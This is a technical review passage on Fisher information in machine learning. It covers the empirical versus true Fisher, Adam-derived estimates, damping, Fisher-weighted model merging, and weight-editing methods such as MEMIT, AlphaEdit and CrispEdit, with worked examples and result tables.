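Later work mostly accepts the theoretical objections to the empirical Fisher but still uses it. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (2024) calls it biased, though less so as the model's predictions approach the true label distribution. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) offers a modified version that came closer to exact natural gradient updates than either the empirical Fisher or one estimated from sampled labels, and was much less sensitive to damping. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the empirical Fisher is still common in elastic weight consolidation, where its advocates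 argue that the exact Fisher takes too much computation and that the two should behave alike near a good optimum. *Complete-SVD* (2026), on compressing language models, justifies using the empirical Fisher by arguing that the correct label matters most for the loss.

The objection about networks that fit their training data closely still stands, and the argument that the empirical Fisher saves compute looks weak when a single sampled label is enough for the true Fisher. Coordinate independence doesn't decide between them either, since Martens showed that the empirical Fisher approximately preserves it. The true Fisher is clearly the better choice for limiting output change, because the formula KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ holds for it, and a budget in nats is meaningless if the labels come from the data. The empirical Fisher is easier to defend for ranking weights by importance.

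### Reusing the optimiser's average

Li and colleagues compare Adam's running average, which they call the Squisher, with the empirical Fisher diagonal, which they call the "Fisher". The comparison mainly tests such rankings.

Adam averages gradients before squaring them, so two examples with gradients of 1 and −1 give 0. The computed diagonal squares each gradient before averaging, which gives 1. The two calculations agree in expectation, after adjusting for batch size, when labels are drawn independently from the model, because the products of gradients from different examples then average to zero. If the labels come from the data, the two may differ, and both are biased estimates of the true diagonal.

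The results, leaving aside merging (where the Squisher also held up), were as follows.

| Use | Computed diagonal | Squisher | No Fisher information | Time to compute the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 75% of an image network's weights (accuracy) | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.5 seconds |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights of BERT-Large to keep (average language score) | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 | 12 minutes |
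| Choosing a helpful earlier training task for BERT (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 14 hours |
| Elastic weight consolidation on ten sets of image classes (accuracy) | 76.0% | 75.3% | 61.8% | 21 minutes |

Loading the Squisher took less than a second in every case. The third row ranks classification and regression tasks only against each other. When the candidates included question-answering datasets, the computed diagonal did better, at 0.31 against the Squisher's 0.26.

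The Squisher is a good guide to which weights matter most, but it is unreliable for estimating how much they matter. This is not a problem in the first three uses, which depend only on relative values, but in elastic weight consolidation the absolute values set the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues had to multiply the Squisher by the number of examples, and they have no formal justification for this rule. With the original penalty strength and no rescaling, accuracy in the last row fell to 61.5%, no better than with no penalty. The Squisher also failed badly on one harder test, which used scrambled digits and did not include the task's identity in the network's input. Accuracy was 29.6%, compared with 48.3% with the computed diagonal and 46.7% with no penalty.

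It is free only to someone who has the optimiser's state, which developers seldom publish along with a model's weights.

### Damping

Choosing a direction with the Fisher metric requires inverting the Fisher matrix F, which is nearly singular. Suppose F has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.0001, and the gradient is 1 along each eigenvector. The natural gradient is then (0.01, 1, 10,000). Almost the whole step lies along the third eigenvector, where F is hardest to estimate and a long step soon leaves the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

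Damping replaces F⁻¹g with (F + μI)⁻¹g, which divides each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue plus μ. With μ = 1, which is 1% of the largest eigenvalue, the step becomes roughly (0.01, 0.5, 1). The step is still the natural gradient where the eigenvalue is much larger than μ, but where it is much smaller, the step is the ordinary gradient divided by μ and F barely affects it.

Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of the output Fisher fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. If so, setting the damping μ to 1% of the largest eigenvalue leaves about 100 eigenvalues above μ. In a model with 1,024-dimensional activations, Euclidean length would then largely determine the step in the remaining nine-tenths of the directions.

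Damping adds ½μ‖δ‖² to the penalty ½δᵀFδ, so steps are also penalized for their Euclidean length. Picozzi proves that, when step size is measured in the damped norm, more damping never increases the natural gradient's advantage over the ordinary gradient and eventually removes it. Moderate damping may reduce the advantage only slightly. In the earlier two-weight example, with eigenvalues 100 and 1, a damping of 1 lowers the natural gradient's advantage in KL from 25.5-fold to 25.3-fold, while a damping of 100 lowers it to 2.2-fold.

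More seriously, damping makes the step depend on the choice of coordinates. With the same two weights and a damping of 1, the step is about (0.01, 0.5). Measuring the second weight in units a tenth as large leaves the network unchanged, but it reduces the second eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 and the second component of the gradient from 1 to 0.1. Adding the identity again, solving, and converting back to the old units gives a step of (0.0099, 0.0099), which points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient.

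The remedy is to transform the damping term too. If the new activation is Ah, the identity has to become A⁻ᵀA⁻¹, which is how a metric transforms. Picozzi tested this on the final activation of Pythia-410M with 12 prompts, damping of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, and transformations that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. With the transformed damping term, the step matched the original to within 10⁻¹². When the identity was left unchanged, the median error was 1.23 times the length of the original step, and the smallest was 0.54 times.

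The close match confirms the algebra and the code, but almost no other result was possible. The damped step still isn't independent of coordinates in the stronger sense, because the transformed term encodes Euclidean length in whichever coordinates the experimenter started with. Picozzi acknowledges this, calling the transported identity consistent but not canonical. A damping term built from the model's behaviour would avoid this arbitrary starting point. For example, the inverse covariance of the activations transforms correctly without adjustment, though choosing the data for it is also a modelling decision. Dropping the near-zero directions doesn't solve the problem, because the usual pseudo-inverse also uses Euclidean length to choose among steps with the same effect on the output.

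Computing the Fisher norm of a given step, √(δᵀGδ), takes a single matrix-vector product and doesn't require inverting or damping G. An experimenter who uses the norm only to scale an existing steering vector therefore avoids the dependence on coordinates that damping introduces. A vector with a Fisher norm close to zero is still a problem, because it would need an enormous multiple to reach any fixed budget.

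## Merging models with Fisher weights

Elastic weight consolidation protects one earlier model while training continues, whereas merging combines the weights of several finished models by arithmetic, with no further training. A developer might fine-tune copies of one language model on mathematics, code and translation, and then want a single model for all three. Averaging the copies' predictions would multiply the computation for each query by the number of copies, but a merged model needs no more computation than one copy.

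The simplest merge is the plain average of the weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model keep the order and usually stay close together. Closeness matters because the loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared Euclidean distance between them, where L is a limit on the loss's curvature in any direction. This bound assumes curvature L in every direction, whereas Fisher merging estimates a separate curvature for each weight.

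### Deriving the merge

Suppose model i finishes training at weights θ_i. Its data define a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, look for one setting that is probable under every model's posterior. As in elastic weight consolidation, they approximate each posterior with a Gaussian that has mean θ_i and precision F_i. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the merge minimises

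Σ_i (λ_i/2)(θ − θ_i)ᵀF_i(θ − θ_i)

where λ_i is a coefficient that the experimenter chooses for each model. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ_i λ_iF_i(θ − θ_i) = 0, and so

θ* = (Σ_i λ_iF_i)⁻¹ Σ_i λ_iF_iθ_i

If every F_i is the identity and the coefficients are equal, the merged model is the plain average of the parents. If every F_i is diagonal, each parameter gets its own weighted average. The formula can also be justified without posteriors. Apart from λ_i, each term in the objective approximates the KL divergence between model i's predictions and the merged model's on the data used to compute F_i, so the merge approximately minimizes the total change in the parents' predictions, weighted by λ_i.

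Suppose a weight is 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, with Fisher values of 9 and 1 and both coefficients equal to 1. The merged value is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.2, whereas the plain average is 2. The summed quadratic loss is ½ × 9 × 0.2² + ½ × 1 × 1.8² = 1.8, against 5 for the plain average. The first model's share falls from 4.5 to 0.18, but the second model's share rises from 0.5 to 1.62. Fisher merging minimises the total, and a parent with small Fisher values can lose by it. (Losses this large are also well outside the range where the quadratic formula is reliable.)

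Fisher values of 900 and 100 would also give 1.2, because with diagonal matrices only the ratio between the two models' Fisher values at each weight matters. If both models are equally sensitive to a weight, the merge takes the plain average of its two values, however important the weight is.

### First experiments

Matena and Raffel used diagonal Fisher matrices, computed with labels from the models' own predictions. For each of three datasets, they merged five BERT-base models that other people had fine-tuned on it. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three. It roughly matched the accuracy of averaging the five models' predictions and took a fifth of the compute to run. They also merged an ImageNet classifier with versions fine-tuned on less familiar images. At the mixing coefficient that worked best on those images, Fisher merging scored about one point higher on ImageNet than plain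 merging.

The Fisher merge had a smaller advantage when they merged RoBERTa classifiers for scientific text with a model that had trained further on text from the same field. On a citation dataset, the original classifier scored 70.5, the plain merge 72.5 and the Fisher merge 73.2. On another dataset, the plain merge scored 81.7 and the Fisher merge 81.3. The standard deviations over five trials were at least as large as these differences, so the experiment shows little about which merge is better.

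Fisher merging took about a sixth as much computation as fine-tuning, and plain merging took about 1/275 as much. Most of the extra computation went into estimating the Fisher values. Estimating them from 256 examples instead of the full training set lowered accuracy on one language task only from 73.4% to 72.7%, which was still above the plain merge.

### Weights that interact

A diagonal Fisher matrix does not capture how a change in one weight can offset a change in another. Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Model A has weights (1, 1), and both inputs are always 1 in its data, so its prediction depends only on the sum of the weights. Model B has weights (3, 0), and its data always have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so only its first weight affects its prediction. For each model, the KL divergence caused by changing the weights is half the squared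 change in its prediction.

| Merge | Merged weights | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Diagonal Fisher | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full Fisher | (3, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal merge is worse than the plain average. It keeps the second weight at A's value of 1 because A is sensitive to that weight, but it doesn't account for how lowering the second weight would offset the rise in the first. The full matrix gives weights that fit both models exactly, with the second weight at −1. That is outside the range between the parents, where a diagonal merge can never go. Leaving that range is harmless in a linear model, but in a deep network it could take the merge far from the points where the Fisher matrices are accurate.

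In this example, each model's Fisher matrix is the average of xxᵀ over its inputs. RegMean, a regression-based method from Jin and colleagues, uses the same averages for each linear layer of a network. It seeks the weight matrix W whose outputs are closest, in squared Euclidean distance, to each parent's outputs on that parent's own inputs. If X_i is the average of xxᵀ for model i, the solution is

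W = (Σ_i W_iX_i)(Σ_i X_i)⁻¹

RegMean therefore accounts for interactions between a layer's inputs, but it treats all the layer's outputs as equally important. K-FAC adds the missing factor U_i, which describes how strongly each output affects the model's predictions. The merged matrix then has to satisfy

Σ_i U_iWX_i = Σ_i U_iW_iX_i

When every U_i is the identity, this reduces to RegMean. The K-FAC version is harder to solve because a sum of Kronecker products is not usually a Kronecker product, so it can't be inverted one factor at a time. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) credit Tam and colleagues with using K-FAC this way and treating the merge as a linear system.

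RegMean and K-FAC merging both need examples from every parent's task, or factors already computed from them. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) aims to remove this requirement by estimating the covariances without data.

### Preventing interference during training

Porrello and colleagues use K-FAC during fine-tuning, before the models are merged. They subtract the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get a task vector, then add all the task vectors to the original weights to get the merged model. Task B's vector τ interferes with task A to the extent that it changes the network's outputs on A's inputs. If the network is approximately linear in its weights near the starting point, the average squared change is τᵀK_Aτ, where K_A is a curvature matrix that K-FAC can approximate. They add this quantity to the loss as a penalty when training on B.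 Computing the penalty requires A's K-FAC factors but none of A's data.

With this penalty, the merged image model reached the 85.8% accuracy reported earlier. Eight separate specialist models averaged 90.9%, and an alternative penalty that needs the other tasks' data reached 85.0%. On six language tasks with T5-base, the alternative reached 81.3%, this penalty 78.7%, and training with no penalty 76.9%. These figures come from networks that Porrello and colleagues made exactly linear in their weights. When they fine-tuned the attention layers of an ordinary image network, the penalty raised the merged model's accuracy from 22.5% to 60.3% with plain addition of the task vectors, and from 78.2% to 83.1% when they also tuned the vectors' scale.

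Subtracting a task vector to remove a skill also worked better with the penalty. Average accuracy on the removed tasks fell from 48.4% in the original model to 3.4% with the penalty and 9.3% without it. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was meant to stay the same, fell from 63.3% to 62.4% with the penalty and 60.5% without it.

The method requires computing the factors at the shared starting point before any fine-tuning, so it can't help with specialists that are already published. Its penalty limits a Euclidean distance between outputs, not a Fisher distance.

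### When the parents are equally sensitive

On a larger language model, ordinary Fisher merging did slightly worse than plain averaging. Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one each on mathematics, coding, general instructions, precise instructions and knowledge recall, then merged them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score over five groups of benchmarks was 0.541 for Fisher merging and 0.551 for plain averaging. TIES, a widely used method that discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts in sign among the rest, scored 0.565. A single model trained on the whole data mixture scored 0.605.

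Their explanation is that the five models had very similar curvature, even though they had learned different skills. Since only the ratio between the models' Fisher values matters, similar curvature makes Fisher merging nearly the same as plain averaging. This explains the lack of a gain but not the small loss, which might come from noise or from interactions like the one in the two-weight example.

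Their own method first undoes the changes that seem unimportant. It scores each weight by (Δw)²v, where Δw is the change from the original model and v is Adam's running average of squared gradients. Up to a constant, this estimates the squared Fisher norm of that one change. The method keeps the highest-scoring changes and resets the other weights to their original values. It then averages the models with weights proportional to √v. Mahdavinia and colleagues also tested each part alone:

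| | Plain average | Average weighted by √v |
|---|---|---|
| All changes kept | 0.551 | 0.536 |
| Low-scoring changes undone first | 0.560 | 0.582 |

Fisher weighting lowered the score when every change was kept and raised it when the low-scoring changes were undone first. Most of these differences are small for single merges. The method also needed the share of changes to keep to be tuned separately for each model. With one share for all five models, neither it nor TIES beat the plain average. Still, the results suggest that Fisher information may be more useful for deciding which changes to keep than how to average them.

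### Recycled squared gradients

Li and colleagues also took their merging weights, which they call the "Squisher", from Adam, and compared them with a computed Fisher diagonal. They merged eight copies of T5-Large, each trained on a different dataset, mostly for question answering. Computing the Fisher diagonals took about eight hours, yet merging with the Squisher worked considerably better.

| Weighting | Average accuracy, final checkpoints | Average accuracy, best checkpoints | ROPES accuracy, final | ROPES accuracy, best |
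|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 48.5% | – | 45.1% | – |
| Computed Fisher diagonal | 53.6% | 59.0% | 12.6% | 39.8% |
| Squisher | 58.0% | 55.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% |

The order reversed when Li and colleagues merged each model's best checkpoint on its own task instead of its final checkpoint. They therefore attribute the Squisher's lead to the instability of merging across tasks and do not conclude that it is the better estimate. In a test on RoBERTa text classifiers with a related formula, the computed diagonal, the Squisher and the plain average all scored between 93.9% and 94.0%.

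About two thirds of the Squisher's lead at the final checkpoints comes from one reading-comprehension dataset, ROPES. Without it, the lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.7. On ROPES, the computed diagonal did far worse than no weighting.

One possible reason is that Fisher values also determine how much each model counts overall. If all of one model's values are ten times too small, the effect is the same as dividing its λ_i by ten. The computed diagonal in this experiment was the empirical Fisher, which shrinks towards zero on training data that a model has nearly memorised. If the final ROPES model had reached that point, it would have had little influence on the merge. An earlier checkpoint would have memorised less, and Adam's average still contains gradients from earlier in training, so both should be less affected. The ROPES scores fit this account, but Li and colleagues did not test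 it. A simple test would be to rescale every model's Fisher values to the same total before merging.

The results also suggest that the weighting doesn't need an accurate estimate of curvature at the final weights, since the Squisher is a crude estimate and still beat the plain average by a wide margin. Both estimates reflect which weights each task's gradients acted on most strongly, and favouring the model that relied most on a given weight may be enough to help. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the merged model has minimised the KL divergence from its parents. Measuring that divergence directly would show whether it has.

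### Karcher and Fréchet means

Each F_i is accurate only near θ_i, which is a problem if the parents are far apart. The Fisher–Rao distance between two models avoids this problem by recalculating the Fisher matrix at every point on the shortest path between them and adding up the Fisher norm of each small step. For a distance d, the Fréchet (or Karcher) mean of several models is the point θ that minimises Σ_i λ_i d(θ, θ_i)². With Euclidean distance, this is the ordinary weighted average.

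Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, define their merge as the Karcher mean under the Fisher–Rao distance. They cannot compute that distance for a large language model, so their algorithm uses a sphere instead:

1. Divide the weights into blocks, such as layers, and scale each block to length 1.
2. For each block, find the point on the sphere with the smallest total squared angle to the parents. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the average direction of the parents.
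3. Rescale the result to a typical length, such as the average length of the parents' blocks.

The angles are Euclidean, and the basic algorithm uses no Fisher matrix, although Wang, Ye and Yin say one could add an estimate of it. The sphere mainly corrects the shrinkage that plain averaging causes when vectors point in different directions. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length of about 0.71.

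The tests merged models from the Qwen2.5-14B family and compared average scores on five benchmarks. With two models, the method scored 0.597 and plain averaging scored 0.577. With five models, the method scored 0.610, compared with 0.557 for Model Stock, the best alternative, and 0.542 for plain averaging. TIES scored only 0.253. The comparison did not include Fisher merging.

The gain with two models is hard to attribute to the geometry. According to the paper, the spherical mean of two models reduces to SLERP, a standard interpolation method, but SLERP scored only 0.575. The difference in scores presumably comes from details such as how each method rescales the result. The larger gain with five models is good evidence for the algorithm as a whole, but it doesn't show that Fisher–Rao distance is a better basis for merging.

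da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, do start from a true Fisher–Rao distance, but it is a distance between distributions over weights rather than between predictions. They represent each model by the Gaussian with mean θ_i and precision F_i, and seek the Gaussian closest to all of them. The distance between two general Gaussians has no closed form, so they use an upper bound:

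d² ≤ 2(θ − θ_i)ᵀF_i(θ − θ_i) + 2s_i²

Here s_i depends on the precisions but not on θ. Dropping s_i and minimising the remaining terms gives the Fisher merging formula. Fisher merging therefore approximates a Fréchet mean, and using diagonal matrices adds a further approximation to the original distance.

The main concern with merging is that different weights can compute the same function. In a network that computes θ₁θ₂x, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6x. Their Fisher matrices are identical, so diagonal Fisher merging and plain averaging both give (0, 0), a network whose output is always zero. Using the full Fisher matrix doesn't help, because every solution to the merging equation gives zero or a negative multiple of x. Full fine-tuning from a shared starting point makes such sign flips unlikely, but the problem is harder to avoid with LoRA, because many different pairs of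 thin matrices have the same product.

da Silva and colleagues therefore align the LoRA factors before averaging them, and use a distance that ignores differences between equivalent pairs. They define this distance from the factors alone, without data or predictions, so it is not a Fisher distance. On eight image tasks, their merged model kept on average 77.1% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 63.8% for adding task vectors and 76.4% for the strongest baseline. That baseline draws on task singular vectors, which Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses to reduce interference between tasks. da Silva and colleagues also gave the baseline's averaging rule the same expanded LoRA updates as their own method, and it scored 76.0%. The new averaging rule itself therefore seems to add about one point.

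### Safety behaviour after a merge

Matena and Raffel, Li and colleagues, and Mahdavinia and colleagues tested their Fisher-weighted merges on benchmarks of skills such as classification, question answering, mathematics and coding. These benchmarks don't show whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests, or whether Fisher weighting preserves refusals better than plain averaging does. Wang, Ye and Yin say their method does not resolve the safety problems that can arise from combining models trained under different constraints.

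Merging can damage behaviours that the reference prompts don't test, because each F_i measures sensitivity only on the prompts used to compute it. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, a weight that mainly affects refusals will have a small Fisher value. If another parent's task relies heavily on that weight, the merge will take that parent's value, regardless of the effect on refusals. A developer could include harmful requests among the reference prompts, or add a safety-trained parent with a large λ_i. Neither step would guarantee that refusals survive, because the merge can still change one parent's behaviour a lot if that reduces the total change across parents.

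## Editing weights under a Fisher penalty

Merging combines whole sets of skills, whereas knowledge editing changes single facts in a model's weights, such as who runs a company, without retraining the model. A common benchmark is CounterFact, a set of false statements that a model is unlikely to have learned already, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers give an edited model three scores. Efficacy is how often it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, generalisation is how often it still does so when the prompt is reworded, and specificity is how often it still assigns the right answer the higher probability for neighbouring facts that the edit should not change.

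### Editing as least squares

Most editing methods change one weight matrix, W, in each of several layers. W is the second matrix of the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Researchers call the input to W a key and its output a value because the matrix seems to work like a lookup table. For example, a key for "Eiffel Tower" produces a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

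To edit a fact, the editor first uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model give the new answer. It then needs a change D in the weights that sends the key to this new value. Put the keys of the new facts in the columns of a matrix K, and the gaps between the desired and current values in E. The change should satisfy DK ≈ E. It should also have little effect on the keys of earlier edits, K_p, and on the keys K₀ that the model computes on reference text, usually Wikipedia. This gives a least-squares problem:

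minimise ‖DK − E‖² + ‖DK_p‖² + λ‖DK₀‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and λ sets how much the reference keys count. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update that MEMIT, a method from Meng and colleagues, uses:

D = EKᵀ(KKᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λC)⁻¹, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues, replaces the penalty on reference keys with a hard constraint. It finds the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are above a threshold, then uses a projector P to remove any part of D that would act on them. If the other eigenvalues were all zero, the edit would leave the value of every reference key unchanged. AlphaEdit also penalises the overall size of the change, with a strength the user sets.

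### Where output sensitivity cancels

Dividing C by the number of reference keys gives the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs, which is the input factor X in K-FAC. K-FAC approximates the squared Fisher norm of the weight change D as tr(UDXDᵀ), where U is the factor for output sensitivity. Up to a constant factor, MEMIT's penalty is this expression with U replaced by the identity, so it ignores how strongly later layers respond to a change in this layer's output. RegMean makes the same replacement when merging models.

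Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove that this omission makes no difference if the edit must hit its target exactly. The problem is then to minimise tr(UDXDᵀ) subject to DK = E, and the solution is

D* = E(KᵀX⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀX⁻¹

which doesn't contain U. To see why, write any other change that meets the constraint as D* + R, so that RK = 0. The cost of D* + R is the cost of D*, plus the cost of R, plus a cross term. The cross term contains the factor RK and so is zero. The cost of R can't be negative, so D* is the cheapest change whatever U is. The constraint has already fixed everything that the edit does to the value of the edited key, and the only remaining choice is how other keys respond.

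For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, X is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the key is (1, 1). Each row of D* is then the required change in that output times (0.01, 0.99). Almost all of the edit is to the weights on the input that is usually small on the reference text. Its Fisher penalty is 25.5 times smaller than that of an edit that splits the change equally between the two inputs, and this ratio is the same for every U.

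The cancellation depends on the exact constraint. MEMIT allows the edit to fall short of its target, and it matches D* only as λ goes to zero and with no earlier edits. With U in the penalty, an edit to a single key k, with s = kᵀX⁻¹k, would achieve a fraction s/(s + λu) of the required change along an output direction with sensitivity u. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, that fraction is 50% where u = 10 and 99% where u = 0.1. MEMIT's objective omits U, so its edit achieves 91% in both directions.

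These editors use only keys as information about the rest of the model, so the choice of reference text strongly affects the results. Kwon and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with text that the model itself generated, starting each of 100,000 samples from one random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 79.9% with the generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia.

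### Fixing a score instead of a value

Accounting for output sensitivity has the largest effect when the editor specifies only the change in the answer and leaves the value free. Picozzi edited 30 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 this way, raising a log-odds score by 5 for each fact. Many changes to the activation would do this, so Picozzi used the pullback metric G to choose the one that should disturb the output least. This change has the same formula as the smallest step under F in the derivation of the natural gradient, with a damped G replacing F.

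The Euclidean and Fisher edits both achieved the full shift on all 30 facts, so the comparison tests only the choice of direction. The Euclidean edit changed the predictions for other tokens 10.57 times as much as the Fisher edit did (95% interval 8.52 to 13.37). This is a large gain for the Fisher edit, but the caveat about Picozzi's LoRA comparison with plain Adam applies here too, because only the Fisher edit is built to limit output change.

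These edits also leave the weights alone. Picozzi computes each change once and adds it to the activation whenever a rule decides that a prompt concerns the edited fact. Still, the result suggests a possible improvement to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which is to choose the target value with the Fisher metric before solving for the weights. The calculation in *Moir* takes the target as given, so it doesn't rule out a gain at that stage. (Kwon and colleagues' MEMIT runs already included a small KL term when choosing the value.)

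### Projecting onto low-curvature directions

CrispEdit, a method by Ikram and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on the new facts without using a target value, and tries to keep the model's predictions on reference text the same. Formally, it aims to minimise the loss on the edits while keeping a measure of change on the reference text below a tolerance.

The obvious measure is the change in the reference loss. Its quadratic approximation has a linear term, which vanishes only if training has reached a minimum of that loss, and developers rarely train language models that far. Ikram and colleagues therefore subtract the linear term at the network's outputs. If f₀ and f are the outputs before and after the edit and ℓ is the loss, the measure becomes the Bregman divergence

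ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)ᵀ(f − f₀)

For a softmax with cross-entropy loss, the Bregman divergence between the old and new logits is exactly the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one, because the correct token's logit enters the loss linearly and cancels. To second order, this divergence is ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the weight change and F is the Gauss–Newton matrix.

The algorithm has four stages:

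1. Run the model on reference text and compute the K-FAC factors U and X for five layers.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both factors. Each pairing of an output eigenvector with an input eigenvector is a direction in the space of weights, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Protect the directions with the highest curvature, taking just enough of them to account for a fraction γ of the total.
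4. Fine-tune on the new facts. At every step, express the gradient in terms of these directions, set the protected components to zero and convert the result back.

If Q is the gradient for one layer, B_U and B_X hold the eigenvectors, and M is a table of zeros for protected pairs and ones for the rest, then the last stage computes

Q_projected = B_U[(B_UᵀQB_X) ⊙ M]B_Xᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The calculation never forms the full projection matrix, which would be as large as the Fisher matrix itself.

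Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, CrispEdit's constraint permits every change that AlphaEdit's ideal constraint permits. If a weight change D satisfies Da = 0 for every reference input a, the layer's output on the reference text stays the same. The predictions therefore stay the same too, and the squared Fisher norm of D is zero. The converse is false, because a weight change may alter the layer's output without affecting the predictions, and CrispEdit's constraint permits such a change while AlphaEdit's ideal constraint rules it out.

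The proof covers directions with exactly zero effect, but in practice both methods also allow directions with small effects. Suppose a layer's curvatures are as follows.

| | Output eigenvalue 5 | Output eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input eigenvalue 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Input eigenvalue 1 | 5 | 0.1 |

With γ = 0.9, CrispEdit protects the directions with curvatures 50 and 5. A projector that uses only the inputs and forbids the first one protects the directions with curvatures 50 and 1. Neither set of protected directions contains the other. CrispEdit is still the better choice here because it leaves a total curvature of 1.1 unprotected, compared with 5.1 for the projector.

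The projection controls the direction of the edit but not its size. The algorithm never uses the tolerance from the formal problem, so the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the weights move. CrispEdit also passes the projected gradient to Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the step can leave the permitted subspace. Checking the measured KL after each step, as TRPO does, would address both problems. Ikram and colleagues mention trust regions as future work, though mainly as a way to take larger steps.

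### How well CrispEdit works

In their main tests, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from each of three datasets. They asked the edited model each question both on its own and inside a short template with a request for an answer. The model wrote its answers freely, and another language model graded them.

| Dataset | Method | Correct with template | Correct without template | GSM8K (73.5% before editing) |
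|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 76.5% |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit preserved mathematical ability far better than AlphaEdit, and scores on general knowledge and instruction following show the same pattern. Each of these scores comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. CrispEdit also took 4 minutes on ZsRE, compared with more than 7 hours for AlphaEdit. Its edits were less reliable without the template, and AlphaEdit did better in that setting on two of the three datasets. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, the model edited with CrispEdit still answered 77.4% of the edited questions correctly with the template, while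 the model edited with AlphaEdit answered 0.3% correctly and scored zero on GSM8K.

These two methods differ in much more than their projections. Adam-NSCL is a closer comparison. It also fine-tunes with projected gradients, but it computes the projection from the layer's inputs alone. Adam-NSCL answered 16.6% of edited ZsRE questions correctly with the template and scored 39.5% on GSM8K. Projecting from inputs alone also gave a worse trade-off than K-FAC on the small digit classifier. These results are good evidence that the output half of K-FAC helps when the editor doesn't fix the value in advance.

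Adam-NSCL's 16.6% also depends heavily on the grading method. It scored 98.8% on the same dataset when the test supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens and the model had to predict only the next one. When the model generated its own answer to one question, it repeated "endangered species" over and over.

CrispEdit did worse on two other tests. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller model, 3,000 ZsRE edits lowered the instruction-following score from 48.3% to 32.8%. CrispEdit also damaged neighbouring facts more than AlphaEdit did, although it preserved general skills better. Its CounterFact specificity on Llama was 55.2%, compared with 69.1% for AlphaEdit and 89.4% before editing.

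### Whether AlphaEdit's projector does anything

AlphaEdit made most of the edits but badly damaged the model's mathematical ability. If its constraint were as restrictive as the proof suggests, it should have preserved the model's skills and failed to make the edits. Ikram and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit can make its edits only with a threshold so loose that the forbidden set no longer protects those skills well enough.

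Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, at the default threshold on Llama 3 8B, the projector forbids only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions and is almost equal to the identity matrix. Turning it off barely changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity for most penalty strengths. Changing the size penalty's strength had a much larger effect. With a very weak penalty, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. Lowering the threshold to forbid more directions raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because the forbidden directions also carried information that the edits needed.

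This is strong evidence that the size penalty keeps AlphaEdit stable, but weaker evidence that the projector is useless, because the test with the projector off measured only the edits and their neighbouring facts. In AlphaEdit, reference text affects the update only through the projector. When Kwon and colleagues changed that text, GSM8K accuracy changed from 10.9% to 79.9%, which could not happen if the projector had no effect. Kwon and colleagues also chose a threshold for each model and made up to 20,000 edits, against about 1,000 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Blocking a few directions may have little effect on the edited facts but a large effect on skills such as mathematics.

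### A penalty for each weight

FisherEdit drops the projector and weights the size penalty by the Fisher diagonal:

minimise ‖DK − E‖² + ‖DK_p‖² + λ Σ_ij F_ij D_ij²

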